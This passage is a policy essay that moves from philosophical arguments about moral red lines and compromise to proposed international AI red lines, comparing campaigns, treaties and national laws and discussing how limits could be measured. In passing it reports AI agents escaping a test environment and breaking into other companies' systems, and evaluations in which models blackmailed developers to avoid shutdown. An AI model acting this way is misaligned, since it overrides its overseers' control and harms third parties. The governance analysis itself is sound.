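Margalit considers a deal with Stalin acceptable but not one with Hitler. He argues that Soviet communism, however murderous, kept the ideal of a classless society for all of humanity, while Nazism divided humanity into races and excluded some of them. John Gray, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, replies that Lenin also put whole groups of people outside morality. Lenin spoke of cleaning Russia of "vermin", including the rich, and ordered the public hanging of at least a hundred wealthier peasants. Gray thinks Churchill chose correctly between two radical evils, which is a simpler defence of the alliance and doesn't require finding anything redeeming in Stalin.

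The word "maintain" causes more trouble in practice. The reviewer in Commonweal observes that merely negotiating with a government can give it legitimacy, and Rostbøll makes a similar point in the lecture *Respekt og kompromis*. If giving a regime legitimacy counts as maintaining it, Margalit's rule forbids nearly every agreement with an inhuman regime, including the alliance with Stalin that Margalit defends. If it doesn't count, the rule permits a great deal of useful help to tyrants.

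Hoover (2010), in *On compromise and rotten compromise*, complains that Margalit relies on cases that historians have already judged, such as those involving Hitler, where we know what happened next. Negotiators have to guess whether a deal will prop up a regime, and Margalit's book gives them little help. This criticism is fair, though Margalit claims only to supply a moral vocabulary and admits he may have some of the history wrong.

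A deeper objection is that compromise may have no special moral limits of its own. Wendt (2024), in *The limits of compromise*, imagines parties who agree completely about the merits of a proposal. If two governments both wanted to preserve slavery, their agreement to do so would be just as bad as one reached through painful concessions. The deal is wrong because it preserves slavery, regardless of how the governments reached it. Wendt concludes that the limits of compromise are the limits on what anyone may do.

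Wendt is probably right, but Margalit's question is still useful because negotiators rarely commit the cruelty themselves. They agree to let it continue, and the ordinary rules against killing and enslaving don't determine how much of that is allowed.

Wendt also distinguishes a duty to refuse a compromise from a permission to refuse it. A party that has always stood for decriminalising drugs may turn down a milder reform to protect its integrity, even if the reform would be better overall. But integrity doesn't make it wrong to accept the reform. A red line needs a stronger reason, and there are at least four candidates.

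### Rights as side constraints

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a right is a "side constraint", a limit on what each of us may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations of that same right. Suppose a riot will kill five people unless a sheriff frames and executes one innocent person. If the aim is to have as few murders as possible, the sheriff should do it, but on Nozick's view the innocent person's rights forbid it.

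A side constraint rules out doing the forbidden thing yourself, however good the results. It gives much less guidance on how to deal with others who do it. A government that accepts a side constraint against torture must not torture, but the constraint alone doesn't settle whether it may buy oil from one that tortures.

Consent can permit an act that would otherwise violate someone's rights. A surgeon may cut a patient who agrees to the operation, and on Nozick's view people can give up most of their own rights if they choose. Nozick largely avoided the question of whether constraints still hold when breaking one would prevent a catastrophe.

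### Rights that the law never suspends

Human rights treaties let governments restrict many rights in an emergency. A government facing an insurrection may impose a curfew, but it may not torture anyone, because the UN Convention against Torture of 1984 rules out every justification, including war and public emergency.

In 2002 a Frankfurt police officer threatened a kidnapper with severe pain to make him reveal where he had hidden an 11-year-old boy, who was in fact already dead. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2010 that the threat was inhuman treatment, and that even trying to save a child's life could not justify it.

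Some prohibitions also limit what states may agree to. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states as a whole accept as allowing no exceptions. So two governments can't make a valid treaty to trade slaves, even if both would gain. Margalit regards such treaties as rotten compromises in legal form.

The law rules out bargaining over exceptions but leaves room to argue over definitions. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. Under that reading the ban covered less, although nobody had repealed it. The list of peremptory norms is also short, and adding one requires very wide acceptance among states, so this ground for refusing to compromise is of little use against a new danger.

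### Harm that nobody can undo

John Stuart Mill thought people should be free to make most bargains, but not to sell themselves into slavery, because doing so would end their freedom to choose. Arthur Kuflik, whom Wendt discusses, similarly holds that people cannot give up their moral autonomy, so complete and irrevocable enslavement would not be open to negotiation.

The same reasoning applies to whole societies. Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild.

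For less extreme harms, irreversibility is a reason to wait. Suppose a dam would be worth 10 if built now and 9 if built next year. It would destroy a valley worth either 16 or nothing, with equal odds, and next year we will know which. Building now yields 10, and promising never to build yields 8 on average. Waiting yields 16 if the valley turns out to be valuable and 9 if it doesn't, or 12.5 on average. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general argument in 1974.

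Irreversibility rules out rushing into a choice that we could make better later, but it doesn't support a permanent ban unless the harm would also prevent us from learning from it. Almost every choice is irreversible in some respect, including the choice to wait, since people can die while regulators study a new medicine.

### Harm to people who aren't at the table

Margalit says that most rotten compromises come at the expense of a third party. Czechoslovak representatives came to Munich, but the other governments didn't let them take part. Enslaved people had no delegates at the Constitutional Convention.

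One objection to a compromise is that the people it puts at risk haven't consented to it. I can sell my own house cheaply to settle a quarrel, but I have no right to sell yours. When two parties trade away someone else's safety, their own satisfaction does very little to justify the deal.

Taken literally, this principle would forbid most of politics, because nearly every agreement hurts some outsider. A trade deal may bankrupt a factory in a country that didn't sign it. The principle is plausible only for serious harms, and often the parties can invite the people affected to join the negotiations, or compensate them, instead of abandoning the deal. Future generations are the exception, since nobody can invite them. The parties may still take risks that affect only themselves.

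### Can a prohibition be absolute when the harm is only possible?

These grounds are easiest to apply when everyone knows what an act will do, but usually nobody does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. One will relieve it. One of the others will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor should surely choose the drug that merely relieves the complaint, although one of the others would be better. What we ought to do depends on the evidence we have, so a prohibition needs a threshold for how likely the harm must be.

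Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that absolutists have no good answer to how we should act when we are unsure whether an act is forbidden. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. We aren't sure whether the skier means to kill them. If so, shooting may be permissible. If it is an accident, the skier is innocent, and an absolutist says nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person.

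A ban on every act with any chance of killing an innocent person would be impossible to live with. If courts applied the same standard to punishing the innocent, they could not imprison anyone. So the absolutist might choose a cut-off and say, for example, that shooting is wrong only if the chance that the skier is innocent exceeds 5 percent.

Suppose a second skier on another slope threatens another ten people, and each skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent. The absolutist has to permit each shot considered alone but forbid shooting both skiers, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 percent.

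The problem grows with repetition. If a rule allows acts that each have a 1 percent chance of causing the forbidden harm, 100 such acts have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of causing it at least once. The harm becomes more likely than not at the 69th act. These figures assume the risks are independent. If they all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a chemical is poisonous at all, the total risk may stay at 1 percent.

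In *Deontology, Individualism, And Uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the cut-off by arguing that we owe the duty not to kill to each person separately. If the evidence justifies shooting each skier, neither can complain that we also shot the other, so there is no reason to add up the risks. This argument works fairly well for the skiers, but not when the same people bear every risk. If 100 acts each have an independent 1 percent chance of poisoning a city's water, every resident faces about a 63 percent chance of having their water poisoned, and so has good reason to add up the risks.

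Capping total risk directly limits the danger to the city. If the cap is 5 percent, five of these acts are permissible because their combined risk is 4.9 percent, but a sixth would exceed the cap. Alternatively, 100 acts could go ahead if each had no more than about a 1 in 1,950 chance of causing the harm.

But somebody has to decide which acts count toward the same total. If ten companies are each allowed a 5 percent risk, the city faces a 40 percent risk. And once five acts have turned out to be harmless, it seems odd to forbid the sixth because of the risk they posed. The limit makes more sense for choosing a policy in advance than for judging each act as it comes up.

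Threshold deontology replaces absolute constraints with ones that may be broken when respecting them would lead to enough harm. Suppose one may kill an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others. A simple extension to risk would allow a 1 percent chance of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. A hundred such acts would kill one innocent person on average and save 1,000, so the series would be permitted, just as each act is.

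This view is consistent, but any particular threshold looks arbitrary, since it would be strange to refuse to kill to save 999 people but kill to save 1,000. Anyone who wants an exception also has a reason to exaggerate the stakes. Still, Wendt thinks most moral restrictions have such a threshold, and Margalit in effect agrees, since he allows a rotten compromise to prevent something much worse.

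### Why someone who cares only about results might still refuse to bargain

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they have no principled objection to trading one harm for another. They may still want rules that nobody reopens case by case.

One reason to rule out some compromises entirely is predictability. If others know you will never make a certain concession, they can plan around your refusal and needn't waste time or threats trying to change it. Experiments suggest that offering people money for something they hold sacred can even harden their refusal.

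Firm rules are also harder to erode through small exceptions. Each exception may look harmless compared with the last, and the people who grant it seldom see where the series is leading. Margalit notes that fear of this erosion can make people too rigid, because they start to see every concession as the first of many. But firm rules can also make people more flexible, because those who know what they will never give up can worry less about conceding the rest. Margalit doesn't think anyone can say in advance which effect will be stronger.

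The American economist Thomas Schelling gave another reason. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon, which was the most obvious place to meet, though not the best. Schelling called such a solution a focal point, and thought that enemies use focal points to limit wars. During the Second World War, the armies in Europe had poison gas but largely didn't use it on the battlefield. Both sides could recognise a limit of "no gas" without discussing it, whereas allowing a little gas would have required them to agree, in the middle of a war, on how much, where and against whom.

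This argument supports lines at focal points, such as zero, a river or a border, much better than it supports arbitrary ones. If the limit is 7 percent, people will soon suggest raising it to 8.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" for a consequentialist to obey a rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. Consequentialists who do this can reply that people are often wrong when they think breaking a rule would do more good, especially when they stand to gain from it. That is a good reason to distrust apparent exceptions, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

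A refusal to compromise can also be a bluff. In 1977 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, told the Israeli parliament that Egyptian land was as sacred as the valley where God spoke to Moses. Margalit describes this as a bargaining tactic that happened to work. The tactic was also dangerous, because a leader who calls something holy can't easily back down, and two leaders who do so over the same land may end up at war.

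### When refusing makes things worse

Refusing to compromise on moral grounds does not necessarily help anyone. If Churchill had refused to fight alongside Stalin, Hitler might have won. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison called the Constitution "an agreement with hell", but if the northern states had refused to sign it, the South might have kept slavery without any northern opponents in its government.

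Gutmann and Thompson's comparison with the status quo is therefore hard to avoid, even for people who reject their general enthusiasm for compromise. May offers a way to use it without allowing every value to be traded for any other. Wendt reports that May thinks a concession on racial equality is justifiable only if it leads to more racial equality later, so it could not be made in exchange for lower taxes. Margalit's exception has the same form, since only preventing worse cruelty and humiliation can justify accepting some.

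An exception like this can't be bought with money or territory, but it invites blackmail. If I will tolerate some cruelty to prevent worse, you can get your way by threatening worse. Margalit struggled with this when an audience member asked about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons. He answered that a deal may be acceptable only if the regime is really coercing you, and that there is no general rule.

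People also claim that a compromise is necessary when it isn't. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, defended the forced repatriations after Yalta as the way to get British and American prisoners back and stay on good terms with Moscow. The Soviets held about 25,000 of those prisoners, so the concern was real. But according to Gray's review, Margalit found "not a shred of evidence" that the Soviets had threatened reprisals, or that refusing would have ended the alliance.

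### Questions for a proposed red line

These arguments give anyone who proposes a red line several questions to answer:

1. Would crossing it be wrong even if everyone at the table wanted to? If not, it is probably a bargaining position.
2. Who would suffer, and can they consent? People may accept a danger to themselves that nobody may accept for them.
3. Does it forbid only causing the harm, or also helping, tolerating and trading with those who cause it? Margalit's "maintain" shows how much can depend on one verb.
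4. How likely must the harm be, and who adds up the risks? A limit on each act may permit a disaster if there are many acts or many actors.
5. Could people undo the harm or learn from it? If so, a delay may do as well as a ban. If a deal tolerates the harm for a while, it needs an end date that the present victims will live to see.
6. Is the line somewhere that rivals would recognise without long explanations, and who can redefine its terms?
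7. What emergency would justify crossing it, who would decide, and could somebody create that emergency on purpose?
8. What will happen if the other side walks away? Anyone who says that refusal would be worse should have better evidence than Eden did.

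## Which AI harms have been proposed as red lines, and who accepts them?

The most prominent campaign for AI red lines is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The French safety group CeSIA and the AI governance non-profit The Future Society launched it around the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

More than 200 people and 50 organisations backed the campaign at its launch, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. It now counts over 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel prize or a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Some work for companies that red lines would restrict, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's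 chief information security officer. These employees signed as individuals. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, signed as a company, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not.

Signing commits people to less than it seems to, because the campaign gives examples of possible red lines without endorsing any of them and leaves the wording to scientists and diplomats. Someone who signed wants red lines, but may well oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. Leaving the red lines undecided makes it easier to recruit supporters and postpones most of the disagreement.

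The campaign divides its examples into red lines on how people use AI and red lines on how AI behaves. The listed uses are nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation of humans, harm to children and superhuman persuasion. The listed behaviours are cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and AI that nobody can switch off. Many harms could fit in either group. A red line on surveillance, for example, could apply to police who use AI to track protesters or to the developer of an AI agent that helps them.

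The campaign held six workshops in five countries and reports that the same six domains came up independently in each: children's safety, mass manipulation, autonomous weapons, offensive hacking, CBRN uplift and loss of control. The workshops were probably less independent than this suggests, because people who attend a workshop on red lines tend to have read the same proposals. The list is also incomplete. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes the London workshop of December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries also discussed two topics that are not separate domains on the list: AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice.

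### Will governments meet the deadline?

As of early December 2026, governments have almost certainly not agreed on red lines for AI, and none of the autumn's declarations on frontier AI prohibits anything.

The campaign had suggested that states first endorse some initial red lines at the Indian AI summit in February, then define them more fully at the UN dialogue in July. It also suggested that by December, either the General Assembly invite negotiations or a group of willing states start work on a treaty. The Call for Control comes closest to this, but its leaders only asked states to explore a new institution.

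Guterres has in effect set a later date by asking for a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that the framework should include countries worldwide. Even if states finish it on time, a framework for managing risks would not have to prohibit anything.

Governments could still agree on red lines after the deadline. The campaign gave them 15 months, while negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

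### Comparing the lists

Before the campaign began, Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines at a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. The signatories of their statement included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Under the proposal, AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about whether it could do any of these things.

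UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) opposes social scoring and mass surveillance. It also says that people should not, as a rule, leave life and death decisions to AI.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is binding and prohibits manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and scraping images of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases. It also bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as finding a missing person or stopping a terrorist attack.

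In Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In the speech *HRC63* (2026), Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines. Including the supply chains was sensible because it brings in the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies make the chipmaking machines and the chips. Türk also called for independent verification and closer cooperation on security among AI companies, and promised to write to the companies about risks they could reduce themselves.

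Türk said AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. OpenAI had disclosed such an escape by its agents seven weeks earlier. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that 15 American state attorneys general demanded that evidence about the incident be preserved, and that evaluations from more than one laboratory have found blackmail.

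| Harm | Global Call examples | IDAIS Beijing | UNESCO | EU AI Act, Article 5 | US–China, 2024 | Türk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch decisions | Yes | No | In part | No | Yes | No |
| CBRN uplift | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Sexual abuse material involving children | Yes | No | No | Since 2 December 2026 | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | In part |
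| Autonomous killing | Yes | No | In part | No | No | Yes |
| Mass surveillance | Yes | No | Yes | In part | No | No |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | No | No | In part | No | No |
| Offensive cyber capability | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Undisclosed impersonation | Yes | No | Asks for disclosure | No, but another article requires disclosure | No | No |

The scientists in Beijing and the legislators in Brussels named none of the same harms. The scientists worried about what AI systems might do, while the legislators worried mostly about how companies and police might use them.

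The campaign also makes its examples sound more widely accepted than they are. It says the United States and China have agreed to its nuclear line, but that line covers "critical command-and-control decisions" as well as the launch itself, and the statement in Lima does not cover those decisions. It cites the 193 UNESCO members that adopted the text against mass surveillance, but one of them, China, still watches its citizens extensively. It presents OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model with critical hacking ability as a red line in practice, but the promise is a threshold, because OpenAI may continue once it has the right safeguards.

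### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

Governments could build an international agreement more easily if many of them already banned the same things at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) checks whether they do. A "middle power" here is a place that influences how people use AI but hosts no frontier developer. The sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, but not the United States or China.

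The researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026, and found 101 that dealt with general-purpose AI. They used an AI model to find many of the relevant passages and checked each one against the original text. They sorted prohibitions into three kinds. A use prohibition forbids an application, such as scoring citizens. A capability prohibition forbids a system from being able to do something, however it is used. An outcome prohibition forbids a harmful result, however it came about.

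Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 prohibit uses of AI, 24 prohibit capabilities and 13 prohibit outcomes. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, mostly from non-binding documents.

The international debate, by contrast, is largely about capability. The difference matters because a regulator can test a model's capabilities before its release but can punish misuse only after it happens.

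The gaps in prohibitions are largest where the potential harm is greatest. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition on AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capability. In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. The campaign's six domains cover only 43 percent of all prohibitions. Schwab and colleagues suggest that governments ban things where they already have a suitable law to extend, such as a criminal code or an online safety act.

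Most of the absolute prohibitions (27 of 39) also specify no way to detect a breach. Conditional prohibitions more often specify one, because they usually belong to a regulatory system that already has supervisors.

One of the study's authors works at The Future Society, which co-runs the campaign, but the results do little to support the campaign. If anything, they may understate how much national law covers. The study leaves out defence and national security, so it couldn't have found a ban on autonomous weapons. Making nerve gas is a crime in most countries with or without AI, so a country with no AI rule about nerve gas isn't permitting it. Kenya can't inspect a model in a Californian laboratory, which may be why it regulates the use of AI instead.

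### The lines that pass clearly

Proposed red lines can be judged by who would suffer, whether they could consent, whether anyone could undo the harm, and how strong the case for exceptions is. These criteria are a better guide than wide acceptance, which doesn't make a red line good, and some good red lines have few supporters.

The ban on letting AI decide to launch **nuclear weapons** best meets that standard. A nuclear war would kill people in countries not involved in it, and nobody could reverse it. The limit is also easy to recognise, because either a person or a machine makes the decision. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

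In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, has made no comparable promise. The best case for letting a machine make that decision is deterrence, since a state that fears a first strike could kill its leaders might want a machine that would retaliate without them. But it could get much the same protection by authorising surviving officers to retaliate.

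The red line for AI in nuclear command should stay close to the launch decision. Banning all AI there could do harm, because AI that recognises false alarms could make war less likely. But a narrow line can also become a formality, since a president with six minutes to consider a machine's recommendation would still formally be in control. The Future Society's report warns that AI could shorten the time for a decision until human oversight means very little.

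**CBRN uplift** also passes, at least for chemical and biological weapons. The harm would fall mainly on third parties, the release of an engineered disease might be irreversible, and nearly every state has already renounced these weapons. Several participants in London therefore preferred to apply the existing treaties to AI, partly through court rulings, instead of negotiating a new and possibly weaker one. In March 2026, the inspectorate for the chemical weapons treaty began listing ways AI could be misused.

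Red lines need careful wording. Participants in London discussed forbidding AI from generating formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that someone could use to make a weapon. Taken literally, this would stop a model from giving the formula for chlorine, which is in school chemistry books, because armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War. The Beijing scientists chose more sensible wording, referring to AI that "substantially" increases someone's ability to design such weapons.

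Nuclear weapons complicate the CBRN red line because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep them. Those states are unlikely to ban AI from their own weapons laboratories. They might well agree to keep AI help with nuclear weapons from everyone else. That would be useful, but many other countries would see it as another privilege for the five.

**Sexual abuse material involving children** is the clearest case in ordinary law. Children can't consent, and no government openly bargains for permission to produce it. AI can make such images of real children, and The Future Society reports that the European Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, have opened investigations into products that did. One objection is that an entirely invented image has no real victim. Partly for that reason, the US Supreme Court struck down a ban in 2002 on images that merely appeared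 to show minors, though obscene ones remain illegal.

A ban on making or sharing child sexual abuse material is simple, but the London participants went further and wanted no publicly available advanced system to be able to generate it. This is much more demanding, since an image model that can draw children and can draw nudity can probably combine the two once someone removes its filters. Developers might have to take sexual images out of the training data altogether. That would be reasonable, because almost nobody has a legitimate use for the output. Removing a model's skills in biology or hacking would be harder to justify, because the dangerous skills are also useful.

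### The lines that need narrowing

A ban on **loss of control** would be easy to sign because nobody wants that outcome, but it would change very little. A useful red line has to forbid something that happens earlier, and governments haven't agreed on what that should be. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches. Under ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates, AI must not hurt or deceive people autonomously. New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and about kill switches. India wants a human to approve critical actions. Under the EU's code of practice, developers are not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable.

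Some proposals would forbid too much. In London, participants discussed banning any AI that updates its own weights as it runs. Read literally, that would include a spam filter that learns from each day's messages. The campaign's "termination principle" would ban AI that people can't immediately shut down once they have lost control of it. Nobody can shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a strict reading could end the release of powerful open-weight models. Moonshot and DeepSeek would object, as would many countries that can't afford the alternatives.

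A narrower line would forbid AI systems to copy themselves to computers outside their operators' control or to resist being shut down. It would pass because the harm could be permanent and would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, and hardly anyone has a good reason to want such a system. Even this line might not cover OpenAI's agents, which broke into other companies' systems but aren't known to have copied themselves there. Türk's test would cover them, but Türk didn't say whether an AI that fails it should be deleted, fixed or merely kept off the internet. The Beijing scientists also wanted limits on recursive self-improvement, which are even harder to define.

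Banning **offensive cyber capability** would hinder defenders as well as attackers, because the skills that let an attacker find a flaw also let a defender repair it. A ban may also be too late, since Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, matched Mythos 5 in the British tests.

The campaign's proposal would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, including any that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Whether an agent crosses this line depends partly on how fast defenders are, so an unchanged agent could cross it if software companies became slower at issuing patches.

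A better red line would cover attacks that could cut off a hospital's power or poison a town's water. The victims are civilians, some of whom would die, and international law already restricts such attacks in wartime. Few governments would promise never to use AI for hacking, because they run hacking operations of their own, but a ban on attacks against civilian infrastructure would restrict them much less.

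### The contested lines

Türk supported calls for an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement. He cited reports that autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August 2026 and that Ukraine had field-tested similar weapons. The moral case against autonomous killing is strong because the dead can't be brought back, they didn't consent, and there may be no one to hold responsible for a machine's mistake.

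But there are exceptions. Ships already carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human would be too slow. The campaign avoids this problem by limiting its example to weapons used to kill humans. A harder case is an army defending its country against an invader that jams its radio links, because only drones that can choose targets without asking permission would still work. Some people also expect machines to make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers.

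A ban on weapons that can't tell soldiers from civilians would be easy to justify but would add little, because the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate weapons. Requiring a person to approve each human target is the more important red line, but armies are less likely to accept it while their enemies ignore it.

**Mass surveillance** has the most signatures against it, though governments perhaps agree least about what counts as mass surveillance. A government can endorse UNESCO's text and call its own cameras crime prevention. Even the EU, which has the strictest law on the subject, lets police use live facial recognition in some cases. Many people accept some surveillance in exchange for safety, but only those in a democracy can vote to end it if they change their minds.

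The London workshop proposed a better version, under which no one may use AI to monitor, profile or target people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression. This passes the moral tests because such surveillance helps a regime make its cruelty permanent, and Margalit thought no compromise should do that. It is contested because it needs the agreement of the governments it would restrain most. Those governments would also argue about what counts as "lawful". China already requires AI companies to show that their models won't produce prohibited content on sensitive topics, so it has firm prohibitions of its own, some of which protect the government from its critics.

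**Mass manipulation** is the hardest of these harms to separate from ordinary persuasion, because advertisers, politicians and health campaigns all try to change millions of people's minds. The campaign would forbid deploying AI to manipulate large populations if it persuades better than human experts. Participants in London proposed keeping a system off the market if it could shift beliefs, or make people emotionally attached to it, on a scale that threatened many users' autonomy.

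Most people would probably be pleased if such a system persuaded ten million smokers to quit, which suggests that skill at persuasion isn't wrong in itself. The participants came closer to the problem when they singled out "secret loyalty", where a developer covertly designs AI to serve the developer's interests instead of the user's. A ban on secret loyalty would be much narrower, and would cover something the user plainly hasn't consented to. Protecting children from hidden manipulation is similarly defensible, though some participants warned that broad bans could restrict children's freedom of expression. In other cases, participants couldn't agree on what counts as "material" manipulation or how to prove that AI caused a particular person's distress.

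**Undisclosed impersonation of humans** should usually be illegal, but it is a poor red line. The harm from a single undisclosed chatbot is mostly small and reversible. When the harm is large or permanent, as when a criminal clones a daughter's voice to ask for money, fraud laws apply. A user who asks a chatbot to play a detective doesn't need a reminder in every reply that it isn't one, and a strict rule that AI must never present itself as human would ban this and a good deal of other fiction.

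Disclosure rules work well enough without being treated as red lines. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites began identifying themselves as AI after the national consumer agency recommended it, although companies had resisted at first.

### Speculative harms and present ones

Some critics think that lists like these concentrate on the wrong dangers. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development. The AI researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues replied that imagined future catastrophes distract from what companies already do, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They weren't writing about the Global Call, but the same criticism could apply to its six domains. Schwab and colleagues found that nine of the twelve prohibitions on surveillance fit none of the six, including eight from Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The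 six also leave out AI that decides prison sentences, asylum claims or welfare payments, all of which the London workshop discussed. Türk warned of an existential risk but also asked governments to consider AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment.

The complaint is partly unfair. The campaign's examples include surveillance, and children's safety is hardly speculative. Loss of control is also less speculative than it was in 2023, now that AI agents have escaped from a test and hacked other companies.

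National governments have written dozens of rules about harms they already understand, but almost none about AI models that could help someone start an epidemic. Governments can reasonably wait for shopping chatbots to hurt people before regulating them, but they should not wait for the first victims when a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

States wrote a treaty against torture, even though a government can stop torturing people without help, because victims can't count on their own government to protect them. That precedent counts against one possible defense of the campaign's choice, which is that diplomats should spend their time on dangers that cross borders because a government can end its own surveillance alone.

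So an international list should cover both kinds of harm, though such a list may be hard to negotiate. China might accept a ban on AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons fairly readily if the same text didn't mention surveillance.

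## Can an AI red line be defined and checked precisely enough to enforce?

Nobody should drive dangerously, but the police can't measure danger from the roadside. They measure speed instead, compare it with a fixed limit, allow for small errors in the camera and fine drivers who went too fast. Before anyone can enforce a red line for AI, somebody has to go through similar steps:

1. Name the harm.
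2. Choose a measurable sign of it.
3. Set the level of that sign that nobody may exceed.
4. Add a safety margin.
5. Decide who tests.
6. Decide what follows a breach.

The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". By 28 September 2026, 22 organisations had signed it. Companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. The signatories want governments to turn these into a common threshold, with independent verification and an authority that has the power to enforce it. This partly answers the last two steps, but the statement doesn't specify a measurable sign or the level at which the limit would apply.

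The limit would end once self-improvement became safe. It could still be a red line, as long as nobody could buy an exception before then.

### Choosing a sign of the danger

The signatories worry that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. So the harm they have in mind is progress too fast for people to test and correct, and AI doing AI research is only the likely cause.

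This distinction matters because AI systems already help build their successors. The Future Society reports that participants at the London workshop in December 2025 said this makes any cut-off look arbitrary. A literal ban on using AI to improve AI would forbid much of developers' everyday work.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers where they would set a red line. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

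They were split on whether red lines would help, and even supporters expected difficulties. Some worried that governments would draw a line too early and block useful work, or draw it too late for it to help. A forecasting researcher described a more basic problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, "AI must not escape human control" describes the danger well, but nobody can test a model against it. "No model may solve more than 80 percent of these research problems" is easy to test, but a dangerous model might be bad at those problems and a harmless one might be good at them.

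The study is more useful for these arguments than for measuring opinion. The sample was small, and most of the people invited didn't take part. A single author sorted the answers into themes, and Claude classified positions for the charts. The researchers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response, a definition that covers thresholds as well as prohibitions. The interviews also took place almost a year before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, an event that may have changed some minds.

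The researchers suggested several signs that AI was close to automating AI research, including a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake and AI that made researchers ten times as productive. Several mentioned the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. A frontier researcher assumed that it was doubling about every four months.

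OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a more technical approach. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported in November that he wanted developers to agree on limits, using perplexity as a shared metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower score usually means a more capable model.

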